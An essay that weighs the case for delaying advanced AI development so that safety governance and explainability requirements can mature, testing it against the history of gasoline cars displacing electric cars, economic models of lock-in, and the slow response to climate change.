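# Delaying AI development so that safety governance can mature: the argument and the electric-car analogy

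## The question and the steps of the argument

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work once thought to need a human mind, such as writing prose, finding faults in code or judging a loan application. A handful of companies build the strongest systems and release stronger ones several times a year. Legislatures, courts and standards bodies move more slowly. Some researchers and economists conclude that the strongest AI should be delayed so that tests, laws and explainability requirements (duties to explain what these systems do) have time to mature. Others think the harms of a delay would outweigh its benefits, or that the delay would not last. The question is whether delaying advanced AI is worthwhile if the extra time goes into explainability requirements and governance.

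The "if" matters. A year in which nobody writes a standard or runs a test just moves the same problem to a later date.

A researcher writing in The Conversation in 2023 explained the worry with an image from the writer Stewart Brand, who pictures a society as layers that change at different speeds. Technology sits near the top, where things move fast, and law and infrastructure sit lower down, where they move slowly. On this picture the danger comes when the top layer forces changes on the lower ones faster than they can safely absorb. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe the bind this creates for lawmakers. If they act early, they may entrench rules that do not work. If they wait for conclusive data, people may come to serious harm in the meantime. Both options leave the technology's own timetable alone, and the timetable is what advocates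 of delay want to change. (Bengio and colleagues recommend no policy, this one included.)

### What the words mean

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input and produces a prediction, a classification or something new, such as a paragraph or a picture. Bengio and colleagues give a similar definition in their glossary, and add that most models today learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. During training, a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until its outputs improve. No engineer chose those numbers one by one, which makes the model's decisions hard to explain. If it turns down a loan, for example, nobody can point to a line of code that caused the decision.

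A frontier model is one at or near the top of what current models can do. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold of size or computing power, so the boundary moves as the technology changes. Anyone drafting a delay has to account for this, because a rule about "frontier models" covers different systems each year. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause set its threshold at one named model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which stays fixed as newer models surpass it.

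Explainability is the ability to give the people affected, or a regulator, a true and usable account of why a system produced an output. If a bank hands a rejected applicant the model's billions of internal numbers, the account is true but she can't use it. Giving her a fluent reason with no connection to how the model reached its answer is worse. NIST, the US standards institute, included both requirements in its draft principles for explainable AI. As the law firm Wiley summarizes them in *Can AI Explain Itself*, an explanation has to make sense to the person who receives it and correctly reflect how the system arrived at the output.

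Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a model computes by examining its internal workings. The results go mostly to other researchers. They could help the loan applicant indirectly, since they offer one way to check whether the bank's stated reason is true. But a laboratory could make real progress in interpretability without helping her understand the bank's decision, and someone may be able to explain a simple enough system without any such research. Usage of these terms varies. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) ties "explainability" to the mechanisms inside a system and "interpretability" to what an output means given the system's purpose, which is close to the reverse of the usage here.

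Safety governance means the laws, standards, tests, audits and institutions that determine whether an AI system may be built or used. "Mature" is a vague word, but the World Internet Conference's list of what a prepared country would have in place makes it more specific: law and policy, institutions, standards, evaluation, compliance checks, incident reporting, trained people and international cooperation. Advocates of delay say that much of this is still missing. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (2026) says that the indicators and testing platforms regulators would need to monitor AI in use are "not yet mature".

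### What could come later, and by how much

A delay is any deliberate postponement of more capable AI or of its wide use. It can be a pause, in which work on more capable models stops for a set time or until some condition is met, or pacing, in which the work continues more slowly under an agreed limit. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was talking about pacing when he said that development might have to slow to give society time to "harden" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

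A government or a company could delay any of four stages: research, training, release or adoption. Research is the search for new methods of building stronger models, and training is the long and expensive computation in which a new model learns. A company could also train a model but delay its release, so that nobody outside can use it yet. After release, adoption could still be slowed, so that hospitals, schools and banks take longer to start relying on the model.

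People often confuse pauses on training, adoption and release. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, the economist Joshua Gans (2024) quotes the 2023 letter, which asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and added that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general. He then describes the request as "a pause on AI adoption", but every firm that wanted to adopt GPT-4 could have gone on doing so while training was paused. A delay in release keeps a new model away from the public but leaves it running inside the company that built it, where an accident during testing is still possible.

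The length of the delay matters as much. The 2023 letter asked for at least six months, which might be enough to agree on a set of tests. A few years could be enough to pass legislation, set up a new inspectorate or carry out a serious research program. A delay of decades would give slow harms time to surface, but many people now alive would die before the benefits arrived. Some proposals name no length. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and "strong public buy-in". It could take two years to meet these conditions, or they might never be met.

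Someone can support one of these delays without supporting the others. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI*, argues that people should not build artificial general intelligence (AGI) until they are far more confident of its safety. He takes AGI to mean AI that matches the smartest humans in essentially every field. But he calls a pause on all frontier development infeasible at the moment and not quite warranted yet. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, replied that "Pause NOW" is the strongest and clearest message. Carl Shulman, another participant in that discussion, would back an international agreement but opposes a pause by the United States alone.

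In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement that Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes as a request for the tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. A person could sign it and still oppose every delay currently proposed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) mentions surveys in which a significant fraction of AI researchers favor slower progress, but we can't conclude much from that without knowing what they would slow and for how long.

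Delaying AI development also differs from changing its direction. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists several ways to restrain AI, including a requirement that developers use particular safety techniques in training. Such a rule might slow a company down, but delay isn't its purpose. Likewise, a law requiring every system to explain its decisions would cause a delay only if explainable models took longer to build.

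### The electric car and the six steps

Supporters of delay often cite the early competition between electric and gasoline cars. Around 1900, both kinds competed for buyers. Gasoline cars won, and the industry, the roads and the fuel supply grew up around them. People didn't understand what the exhaust was doing to the climate until decades later, and by then switching had become slow and expensive.

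A supporter of delay would tell the story that way, but each part is a historical claim that could be wrong or only half right. The lesson is also open to question. *We've Seen This Before*, from the transport commentary Freewheeling, considers what would have happened if people had recognized the emerging harms of cars a century ago and acted, and concludes that societies should be ready to control AI. But acting on harms as they emerge is early regulation, which doesn't require postponing the car.

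Put as a general argument, the case for delay has six steps.

1. Early choices of technology become hard to reverse. Economists speak of path dependence when today's options depend on the order of earlier events. They speak of lock-in when switching to a rival technology costs too much for any single user or firm, even if all would gain from switching together. On the other side, governments have forced out entrenched products once the harm was clear, among them the leaded gasoline and the ozone-destroying refrigerants that Gans discusses in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024).

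2. The harms of those choices often show late, when the choice has already set. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* contains a different reading of the past, in which lawmakers left the railroad's tracks and switches alone and regulated the effects of their use, such as rates and worker safety.

3. The same holds for AI. In the mild version, which Gans himself accepts as a risk, one way of building AI gets so far ahead that a safer alternative is no longer practical by the time the harm appears. In the severe version, from *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), AGI "offers no second chances", so governance has to come before deployment. The opposing claim is that people can back out of AI, or could if governments prepared institutions and infrastructure for it.

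4. Waiting yields knowledge about the harms. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reason from a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and they conclude that it should adopt the technology gradually. Gans objects that some harms come to light only when people use the technology, in which case a delay postpones the lesson too.

5. That knowledge makes AI safer and more explainable. This is a separate claim, because a researcher can know exactly what is wrong with a model and have no idea how to fix it. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) the crucial quantity is safety productivity, or how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger from later models. The contrary view, which *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) raises as a possibility, is that a careful developer does more for safety by speeding up,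 since it then has powerful systems to study long before everyone else has them.

6. The gain exceeds the cost, and the delay can be kept. Opponents answer that a delay holds back benefits such as better cancer detection, and that a country which slows down alone loses ground to its rivals.

Even if the electric-car story is entirely true, it supports only the claims about lock-in and late harm and, by analogy, the claim that AI will follow the same pattern. The case for delay needs separate arguments about what people would learn during the delay, how those lessons would affect safety, and what people would lose by waiting.

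The analogy also conflicts with the severe version of step 3. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* bases that version on the claim that people could learn from failures of traditional technologies but could not learn from failures of AGI. This may well be right, but it depends on AI being unlike cars. To use both arguments, an advocate must say which features of AI resemble those of cars and which don't.

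The later a harm appears, the longer a delay has to last to catch it, which is also a difficulty for the argument. Six more months of thought in 1900 would hardly have revealed what a century of exhaust does to the climate. If a harm comes to light only through mass use, no delay is long enough. The argument therefore depends on harms that would surprise people who went ahead but that researchers could have found beforehand if they had waited. Only some of AI's possible harms may be of this kind.

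How strong each objection is depends on the kind of delay. The point about learning through use counts most against slowing adoption, because that learning happens through adoption. It counts less against a pause in training, because people would keep using current models and finding their flaws. They would, however, learn nothing directly about stronger models that had not been trained.

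## How gasoline cars displaced electric cars

In 1900, the first year the US Census Bureau counted motor vehicles, 109 manufacturers built 1,681 steam cars (40 percent of output), 1,575 electric cars (38 percent) and 936 gasoline cars (22 percent). *The role of energy infrastructure in shaping early adoption* (Taalbi and Nielsen, 2021) describes gasoline cars as having "a crushing dominance" a decade later. Economic historians still disagree about why. The reason matters to anyone who uses the case as a warning, because the lesson depends on whether gasoline cars won by accident or because they were better.

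### Steam, electricity and gasoline in 1900

Steam was a trusted technology that had driven ships and trains for decades. The American steam cars of 1900 burned gasoline or paraffin to boil water, and they needed no gearbox, which kept them cheap to build. Foreman-Peck's *'Technological Lock-in' and the Power Source for the Motor Car* gives average census values of $682 for a steam car, $938 for a gasoline car and $1,822 for an electric one.

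Electric cars looked like the modern choice and the natural next step after electric trolleys, which had been transforming city transport since Richmond, Virginia, opened its system in 1888. They were clean, quiet and easy to start, while gasoline cars were noisy and smelly and had to be started with a hand crank that was dangerous and hard to turn. *Car Wars* (Rhodes, 2014) quotes David Kirsch, a scholar of the rivalry, as saying that leading engineers of the day would have predicted a breakthrough in batteries, electric cars everywhere, and gasoline as "a little sideline".

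This was a reasonable guess because most trips were short ones in town, where charging points were never far away and horse traffic made a fast car pointless. The roads outside the cities were terrible.

The largest electric-car venture was the Electric Vehicle Company, which in 1899 merged with the motor division of Albert Pope, a bicycle manufacturer who had become the country's biggest carmaker. The company planned to run 12,000 electric taxis in the major cities but put about 2,000 on the road. The taxis were clumsy and expensive to run, with batteries that weighed a ton and needed replacing after each trip. Newspapers began calling the company the "Lead Cab Trust", and it defaulted in 1907.

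### Gasoline pulls ahead

When the trade journal Motor World printed the census figures in September 1902, it warned that the figures were out of date and that gasoline now led in total output. Gasoline therefore took the lead within about two years of the census, well before most of the events that popular accounts use to explain the change.

Gasoline cars already had several advantages by then. Early buyers were mostly rich men who cared more about touring the countryside than about short trips in town. Oil companies made gasoline as a cheap byproduct of kerosene, and a national network for distributing both existed in 1900, while small towns and farms had almost no electricity. Foreman-Peck puts the American price of gasoline at 11 to 14 cents a gallon between 1899 and 1910, perhaps half what Europeans paid.

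Another cause, according to Kirsch, was Thomas Edison's announcement in 1901 that he was close to a great improvement in batteries. Buyers who believed him had good reason to delay buying an electric car, and many of them bought a gasoline car or no car at all. Apart from a false start in 1903, Edison's iron-nickel battery did not reach the market until 1909. It was only somewhat better than the lead-acid batteries of its day, and it was more expensive.

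By 1904 Olds Motor Works alone was making more than 5,000 cheap gasoline cars a year, which Rhodes says exceeded the whole industry's output of electric and steam cars. Foreman-Peck says that all but 300 of 21,692 American cars in 1904 had internal combustion engines, but he cites no source and may overstate their lead. Ford introduced the Model T in 1908 at about $850 and had cut the price to $600 by 1912. That year Cadillac began selling cars with Charles Kettering's electric starter, which replaced the hand crank.

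The Model T and the electric starter ended the electric car's chances of competing for the mass market, but gasoline cars had already been ahead for years. The explanation for their lead has to be found in the period from roughly 1898 to 1904.

Electric cars sold well in New York until at least 1914, and an average of four American firms a year began making them between 1906 and 1914. In February 1914 the industry's association was still publishing specifications for a standard charging plug. By the end of the First World War, American carmakers had given up on electric passenger cars almost everywhere, though electric delivery trucks lasted into the 1920s.

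### How a lead can settle a market

Economists who think early events influenced the shift from electric to gasoline cars start from the concept of path dependence. Puffert's *Path Dependence* illustrates it with railways. More than half the world's track has rails 4 feet 8.5 inches apart because George Stephenson, who built the first modern lines, had worked on coal tramways of that width, although most engineers since have wanted a wider gauge.

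Increasing returns are one reason this happens. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. Makers may learn to build it better and more cheaply, or each new user may make it more useful to others. For example, each additional gasoline car makes it more worthwhile to open a filling station, which makes the next gasoline car more useful.

The economist Paul David listed three conditions that produce lock-in: the parts of the system have to fit one another, the common choice has increasing returns, and people have put money or training into it that they can't easily get back. The system of gasoline cars, fuel pumps, refineries and mechanics meets all three.

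W. Brian Arthur, an economist at Stanford, turned the idea into a model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). The model has only two technologies and two kinds of buyer, who choose one at a time.

Suppose half of all buyers are gasoline fans. To them a gasoline car is worth 10 units at the start and an electric car 8. The other half are electric fans, with the numbers reversed. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order and each buys one car. Every sale adds 0.1 to the worth of that type of car for everyone who comes later. An electric fan therefore compares two sums:

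- electric car: 10 + 0.1 × (electric cars already sold)
- gasoline car: 8 + 0.1 × (gasoline cars already sold)

If dealers have sold 50 gasoline cars and 35 electric ones, a buyer who prefers electric cars values the electric car at 13.5 and the gasoline car at 13, so she buys electric. If they have sold 60 gasoline cars and 39 electric ones, she values the electric car at 13.9 and the gasoline car at 14, so she buys gasoline despite her preference. Her purchase widens the gap, which gives the next buyer who prefers electric cars even more reason to do the same, and nobody buys an electric car from then on.

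In *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, the market locks in when the lead exceeds the strength of the buyer's preference divided by the gain from each sale. Here that threshold is 2 ÷ 0.1, or 20 cars, so the buyer is indifferent at a lead of exactly 20 and the market locks in at 21.

To see why order matters, take 42 buyers, 21 of each kind, and change nothing except their places in the queue.

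| Order of arrival | Gasoline cars sold | Electric cars sold |
|---|---|---|
| 21 gasoline fans, then 21 electric fans | 42 | 0 |
| 21 electric fans, then 21 gasoline fans | 0 | 42 |
| The two kinds take turns | 21 | 21 |

The tastes, the prices and the machines are identical in all three rows. An economist who knew everything about supply and demand but not the order of the queue could not say which car would win. She could say that one of them almost certainly would, because the lead wanders up and down like a gambler's winnings at a fair coin toss, and a gambler who plays long enough will at some point be 21 ahead or 21 behind. With these numbers it takes 441 sales on average, if an indifferent buyer follows her own taste. A car that starts level has a 50 percent chance. A car with an early lead of 10 has 31 chances in 42, or about 74 percent. (The formula printed in *Arthur's model of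 competing technologies with increasing returns* for this case has its ends reversed: it makes a lead lower the leader's odds.)

Luck matters this much only if the two kinds of buyer are about equally common. If 51 percent of buyers prefer electric cars, gasoline's chance of winning drops from 50 percent to about 30 percent. If 55 percent do, it drops to about 1.5 percent. So even someone who accepts Arthur's model has to ask whether buyers in 1900 were evenly split. If most of them wanted to tour the countryside, most would have favored gasoline.

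The model also shows why late correction is expensive. Just after the market locks, at a lead of 21, a subsidy worth slightly more than 0.1 units would win back the buyers who prefer electric cars. At a lead of 200, the subsidy would have to be worth more than 18 units, which is more than either car was worth to any buyer at the start.

So far, buyers have had different tastes, so the winner was not clearly a bad choice. Arthur therefore added a version in which everyone has the same tastes but one technology improves faster. Technology A is worth 10 at the start and gains 0.1 per sale, while technology B is worth only 4 but gains 0.3. Each buyer sensibly chooses A because it is worth more at the time, and each sale makes A more attractive to the next buyer, so nobody ever tries B. After 90 sales A is worth 19, but B would have been worth 31 if everyone had bought it instead.

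In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, a working paper that preceded the article, Arthur (1983) suggests that gasoline gained its edge over steam between 1896 and 1898, when one or two gasoline designs happened to be better than the steam cars then on sale, and that larger manufacturers then magnified the lead. He cites engineering work from the 1970s according to which a properly developed steam engine might have been as good or better. He warns more generally that when a technology improves with use, the winner may be superior because it won.

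The model leaves out buyers who wait or guess which car will prevail, and sellers who cut prices to win buyers over. If Kirsch is right about Edison's battery, real buyers did wait, and their waiting helped gasoline cars.

### Whether an earlier power grid would have changed the result

Josef Taalbi and Hana Nielsen, of Lund University in Sweden, studied the question with far more data than anyone before them, using a database of more than 36,000 passenger car models that American manufacturers produced between 1895 and 1942. According to Anthropocene's *Q* (2021), a magazine report on the study, they matched each model's specifications with the local market, roads, gasoline supply and electricity generation. They then fitted equations to estimate how those conditions affected a manufacturer's choice between gasoline, electricity and steam.

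Makers of electric cars clustered in counties where electricity had arrived early and generating capacity was growing fast. Paved roads also mattered, because cars with heavy batteries did poorly on rural roads. Price mattered less than the census averages suggest. Electric cars cost more mainly because manufacturers aimed them at wealthy customers, and once Taalbi and Nielsen adjusted for performance and other features, electric and gasoline cars cost about the same. They put the average range of electric cars in the 1910s at about 90 miles per charge in their Scientific American essay, *The New Deal Came Too Late for Electric Vehicles*.

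Taalbi and Nielsen used their estimates of how manufacturers responded to conditions to predict what manufacturers would have built if the United States had had its 1917 or 1922 electricity supply in 1902, 15 or 20 years early. In both cases the predictions favored electric cars, most clearly in big cities. Bakker (2021) writes in *Infrastructure killed the electric car*, a commentary in the same journal, that electric cars might have reached a market share of 68 to 79 percent in the 20-year case. Taalbi and Nielsen consider a divided system the most plausible alternative, with electric cars in the cities and gasoline cars for touring and the countryside.

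Bakker puts the fall in carbon dioxide emissions per car at 60 percent with the earlier grid, while the Scientific American essay gives savings of up to 75 percent per mile traveled in 1940. These are different measures, and neither text explains how they relate. The essay may mean that an electric car emitted 75 percent less per mile than a gasoline car. If so, and if 79 percent of cars were electric and people drove both kinds equally far, average emissions would fall by 59 percent, close to Bakker's figure. This is a guess based on arithmetic, and the essay could also mean a saving across all personal transport.

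Both figures depend on how the electricity was generated, since charging an electric car from a coal plant causes emissions. Bakker's abstract and the essay don't state which power sources were assumed. They can hardly have all been clean, because replacing 68 to 79 percent of gasoline cars with emission-free ones would cut emissions by about the same share, not by 60 percent, unless the remaining gasoline cars were driven more than average.

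The simulation relies on a database of car models, not individual sales, so its results bear most directly on what manufacturers would have offered. It also extrapolates a long way, from differences between real counties to a whole country with a different grid. Counties that got electricity early were probably richer and more urban in ways that no list of local conditions fully captures, so some of the apparent effect of power lines may be due to city life.

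The price and range findings are also less decisive than they seem. Equal prices for equal performance did little to help buyers who could afford only a basic car. The 90-mile range dates from the 1910s, when gasoline cars already dominated the market. Foreman-Peck reports that practical electric cars of the late 1890s needed recharging every 16 miles, while Rhodes gives a range of 40 to 60 miles on good, flat roads. Anthropocene reports that gasoline and electric cars had similar ranges from the mid-1890s to the mid-1910s. Even if that is right, recharging a flat battery took many hours, whereas a driver who ran out of gasoline could buy more and continue.

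If Taalbi and Nielsen are right, the gasoline car's success was not quite the kind of accident that Arthur describes, because twenty years of power-line construction is not a small event. Most American households still had poor electricity or none in the early 1930s because private utilities saw no profit in serving them, and the federal government began lending money for rural lines only under the New Deal. A different result in the car market would have required a different electricity policy decades earlier.

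The finding still involves lock-in, but at a later stage, since carmakers did not go back to electricity after the grid spread. Arthur's working paper describes this pattern as the most common one in practice: people adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the day, and by the time those conditions change, users and supporting equipment have adapted to it.

Chicago is a partial test because electric vehicles lasted longer there than in similar cities. Taalbi and Cermeño (2023), in *Electrifying Chicago*, attribute this partly to the city's ample infrastructure, which owed much to the utility chief Samuel Insull. Foreman-Peck's simpler suggestion is that electric cars were bad at climbing hills, so their makers set up in towns on plains, including Chicago.

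### The case against chance

Foreman-Peck mainly argues that the race took place in four countries and ended the same way in each. He counts the manufacturers that entered the car business between 1895 and 1904 by the type of car they chose to make.

| Country | Gasoline | Steam | Electric | Gasoline share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 426 | 133 | 71 | 68% |
| Britain | 294 | 20 | 20 | 88% |
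| France | 292 | 9 | 21 | 91% |
| Germany | 80 | 2 | 12 | 85% |

He reasons that if steam had had an even chance of taking over each market, it would have had only a 6.25 percent chance of losing all four, which makes luck an unlikely explanation. But this calculation assumes that the four markets developed largely independently, and his own evidence makes that doubtful. American engineers read European journals and bought European cars. As late as 1905, Henry Ford was studying a part from a crashed French car to learn why its steel was so strong. If three countries were partly copying the fourth, their outcomes were linked, and steam's chance of losing all four was higher than 6.25 percent.

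His evidence on timing is harder to answer. In 1897, 40 percent of new American manufacturers chose steam, and the number of firms taking up steam rose from 8 in 1898 to 34 in 1901. If early success led to further success, as in Arthur's model, steam should have kept gaining, but only 6 firms took it up in 1904. The Locomobile, a steam car, had outsold every gasoline car of its time, yet this did not lock in steam. Mass production of gasoline cars cannot have locked the industry into gasoline either, because American firms had largely abandoned steam by 1904, years before the Model T.

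In his view, resources and physics decided the matter. Steam cars were cheap to buy but used a lot of fuel. In an American trial in 1902, they averaged 8.4 miles to the gallon, against 16.1 for gasoline cars. Americans could put up with that while gasoline was cheap and cars broke down too often to travel far, but Europeans, who paid about twice as much for fuel, never could. Meanwhile, the gasoline engine was improving quickly. The average speed of finishers in French road races rose from 11.8 miles an hour in 1895 to 30.8 in 1900, though the comparison is rough because the courses differed in length.

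Most of these numbers concern steam. Foreman-Peck's case against the electric car rests on heavy batteries that wore out within two years, high running costs and the need to stay near a charging station. The last is an infrastructure problem, and he attributes the relatively strong German interest in electric cars to Germany's good electricity supply. In 1905, London used a fifth as much electric power per head as Berlin. Taalbi and Nielsen agree with him that infrastructure mattered. But even in Germany, gasoline attracted nearly seven times as many manufacturers as electricity, which counts against the idea that a better grid would have been enough.

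On his account, gasoline would have won even if history had been rerun. At most, American steam or electric cars might have lasted a little longer; he allows that history mattered "over two or three decades" before economic fundamentals prevailed again. A lasting electric victory would have needed a light, cheap battery, and nobody had one. His argument covers how gasoline won, but leaves open how hard it was to displace once better batteries existed.

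### Business plans, customers and neighboring industries

Kirsch blames much of the electric car's decline on how the industry organized its business. The Electric Vehicle Company sold rides rather than cars, and wanted to run a central fleet with its own depots and mechanics while the market was moving toward private ownership. The company might have failed with any engine, but when it collapsed, the public concluded that electric cars didn't work, and the company's reputation hurt the industry for years.

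Kirsch's explanation leaves more room for a different outcome than Foreman-Peck's does, at least in cities. A better-run taxi company, or one that sold cars to individuals and maintained their batteries, might have kept city drivers in electric cars while rural drivers used gasoline. But one well-managed firm could not have put charging points in every small town, so Kirsch's explanation supports the possibility of a divided market much more than that of a wholly electric one.

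Some historians have looked to the customers for an explanation instead. Many women, including Henry Ford's wife, preferred electric cars, but men usually chose the family car, and they preferred gasoline's power and range. Taalbi has found that the electric car's image as a woman's car followed its decline rather than causing it. Early advertisements addressed businessmen and family men, and manufacturers turned to women only once sales were slipping. The image may still have made a recovery harder.

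Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, point to feedback between carmaking and the industries around it, whereas earlier writers had looked for feedback within one industry, such as falling production costs. According to the economist Richard Nelson, whom Rhodes quotes, more gasoline cars made it profitable to open filling stations along the highways, search for new oil and refine it more cheaply, all of which made the next gasoline car a better buy. Neither Ford nor an oil company could have undone this feedback alone.

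If they are right, a better battery alone would have come too late in 1915, because by then electric cars also needed charging stations, trained mechanics and a rural grid. They list six things that can end a technology's dominance: a crisis in that technology, regulation, a technical breakthrough, a change in taste, a niche market where a rival can grow, and new scientific results. In 1996, they did not expect a rapid move away from gasoline, but they thought regulation could create enough niche markets for the growth of electric cars to become self-reinforcing.

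### Whether the market chose wrongly

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis, the best-known critics of lock-in, doubt that markets ever get stuck with the wrong product. In *Path Dependence, Lock-in and History* (1995), they question whether people keep an inferior technology when they know a better one exists and could profit by switching.

Liebowitz and Margolis distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, a past choice persists but does no harm, like the side of the road on which a country drives. In the second, the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have foreseen the reasons, or fixing it would cost more than the fix is worth. In the third, people are stuck with a mistake that they could have corrected at a gain. They count only the third as a market failure, and they say that nobody has demonstrated a real example. Margolis and Liebowitz (1998) repeat this claim but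 limit it to private markets, saying that less is known about other settings.

They reason that a correctable mistake is an opportunity to make money. In Arthur's example of the slow starter, the owner of technology B could sell it below cost to the first 20 or so buyers and recover the loss later, once B had become the better product. Similarly, if electric cars would have served drivers better, some entrepreneur would have found a way to sell them. Margolis made this argument to Rhodes and added that Tesla might be doing so at that moment. This view rules out an alternative history in which the same people, with the same knowledge, chose electric cars.

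Puffert replies that a profit-seeker can rescue the better technology only if he knows which one it is. Early in a contest nobody knows, and the market may settle on one technology before anyone finds out. He also offers a case close to the kind of correctable mistake that Liebowitz and Margolis say has never been found. British railways used tiny, badly braked coal wagons until the middle of the 20th century, although modern ones would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent. The mines owned many of the wagons, the railways owned the track, and no railway could save much until most of the old wagons were gone. The wagons were replaced only after the government nationalized both industries. Puffert grants that this case may not meet the critics' standard, because no one has worked out what it would have cost to change the ownership rules sooner.

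The critics have the stronger case that car buyers in 1900 were not stuck with a worse car. Gasoline suited what those buyers wanted, and Taalbi and Nielsen's equations put electric cars ahead only with an electric grid that the country did not have. But the entrepreneur in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument acts because he can charge for the improvement. He cannot charge for cleaner air, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they buy his car. An electric car that was slightly worse for its driver and much better for everybody else would have lost in 1900 even without any historical accident or lock-in, and no entrepreneur would have had a reason to promote it.

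## How the climate harm became known and why correction was slow

In 1896, when cars were still novelties, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 to 6 degrees Celsius. The basic science of the climate harm is therefore older than the gasoline car's victory over the electric car. But nobody in 1900 had a reason to connect it with a few thousand motor vehicles. Arrhenius wanted to explain the ice ages, and the fuel he had in mind was coal. In a popular book of 1908, he wrote that industry might noticeably change the air within a few centuries, and he looked forward to the milder weather.

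### Knowledge and adoption side by side

In 1938 Guy Callendar, an English steam engineer, published temperature records that showed the world warming by about 0.005 degrees a year, and he attributed more than half of this to carbon dioxide from burning fuel. Most meteorologists doubted him. Callendar too welcomed the warming, since it might hold off the next ice age.

In 1958 Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii, and within a few years his readings left little doubt that the level was rising. In 1965 a carbon dioxide panel under President Johnson's science advisers expected the air to hold about 25 percent more of the gas by 2000 and warned that the resulting changes could harm people. The remedy it discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans, and it did not propose burning less fuel.

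A National Academy of Sciences panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated in 1979 that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The foreword to its report warned that a wait-and-see policy might mean waiting until it was too late. In 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, was certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, but it could not yet distinguish the observed warming from natural variation. The IPCC first reported a "discernible" human influence on the climate in 1995.

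The table lists these dates alongside the number of cars registered in the United States, rounded from the Federal Highway Administration's historical counts. The counts exclude pickups and most vans.

| Year | Step in knowledge | US cars | Americans per car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1896 | Arrhenius's calculation | 8,000 (in 1900) | 9,500 |
| 1938 | Callendar's temperature records | 25 million | 5 |
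| 1958 | Keeling's first measurements | 57 million | 3 |
| 1965 | Warning from the president's advisers | 75 million | 2.6 |
| 1979 | Charney report | 118 million | 1.9 |
| 1990 | First IPCC report | 134 million | 1.9 |

If the 1965 report counts as the first official warning, a government that held back gasoline cars from 1900 until it knew about the harm would have waited 65 years. It would have learned about the harm even without the cars, because coal was already adding carbon dioxide to the air.

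But ignorance explains only part of what happened. Americans added almost 60 million cars between 1965 and 1990. The world had about 445 million cars when the first IPCC report came out and has well over a billion now, so most of the growth came after the warnings. More time to learn would not have reduced that growth.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge gave the best-known account of this general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, so much else depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

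One of his examples is a British royal commission on the motor car from the first decade of the 20th century, whose members thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The concern was sensible, and tarring the roads solved the problem.

Delay is one way out of the dilemma, since it keeps a technology at an early stage until people understand its effects better. Collingridge preferred another, because he didn't believe anyone could forecast a technology's social effects well enough, however long they studied it beforehand. He advised decision-makers to favor technologies that are easy to change, keep alternatives available, and watch for signs of error. On that advice, a government in 1900 would have let people drive but made sure some electric taxi fleets and battery makers stayed in business.

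### How a technology becomes hard to change

Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that a technology and the institutions around it grow up together and support each other, forming what he calls a techno-institutional complex. He uses this to explain why governments did so little even after the science was reasonably clear.

Correction was slow partly because, once one design has won, manufacturers stop considering other kinds of engine and work on improving the one they have. General Motors, for example, divided engine development among 22 teams, each responsible for a subsystem such as ignition or fuel. A team that has spent decades on ignition has little to contribute to an electric car. Between 1952 and 1995, American companies also financed nearly 90 percent of their investment from their own earnings, so profits from gasoline cars mostly went back into gasoline cars.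 Banks preferred to lend to firms with collateral and a record of repaying, which favored established companies.

Many people also came to depend on the system for their living. The YMCA and the automobile clubs set up schools for mechanics, and universities opened departments of highway engineering. Cement, rubber and paving-brick manufacturers joined the motorists' associations in lobbying for roads, which governments built partly with fuel taxes. New roads led to more driving, which raised more tax for more roads. People formed habits around driving that proved hard to change. Germans resisted autobahn speed limits that would have cut emissions, and in 1995 the United States abolished the 55-mile-an-hour limit it had introduced in the 1970s to save oil.

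Much of this, though, locks in cars in general rather than the gasoline engine. An electric car uses the same roads, parks at the same shopping mall and satisfies the same preference for private transport. The parts specific to gasoline are the engine factories, refineries, filling stations and fuel tax. That is still a lot to replace, but less than Unruh's full list suggests, which helps explain why electric cars have displaced gasoline cars more easily than trains and buses have displaced cars.

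Unruh presents his explanation as a narrative and doesn't test it. He acknowledges that economists did not yet have a good way to model technologies and institutions that evolve together. His article also gives the simpler explanation that the costs of climate policy fall on a few well-organized industries, while the benefits are spread over everyone on Earth, most of whom will never lobby. That would slow correction even if no technology had increasing returns. He thinks the two explanations fit together, which is plausible, but his evidence doesn't show how much each contributed.

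He thinks lock-in can delay the replacement of an established technology but not prevent it. Electric light replaced gas light, which had replaced whale oil, and trucks took over from trains, which had taken over from canals.

### What a late correction costs

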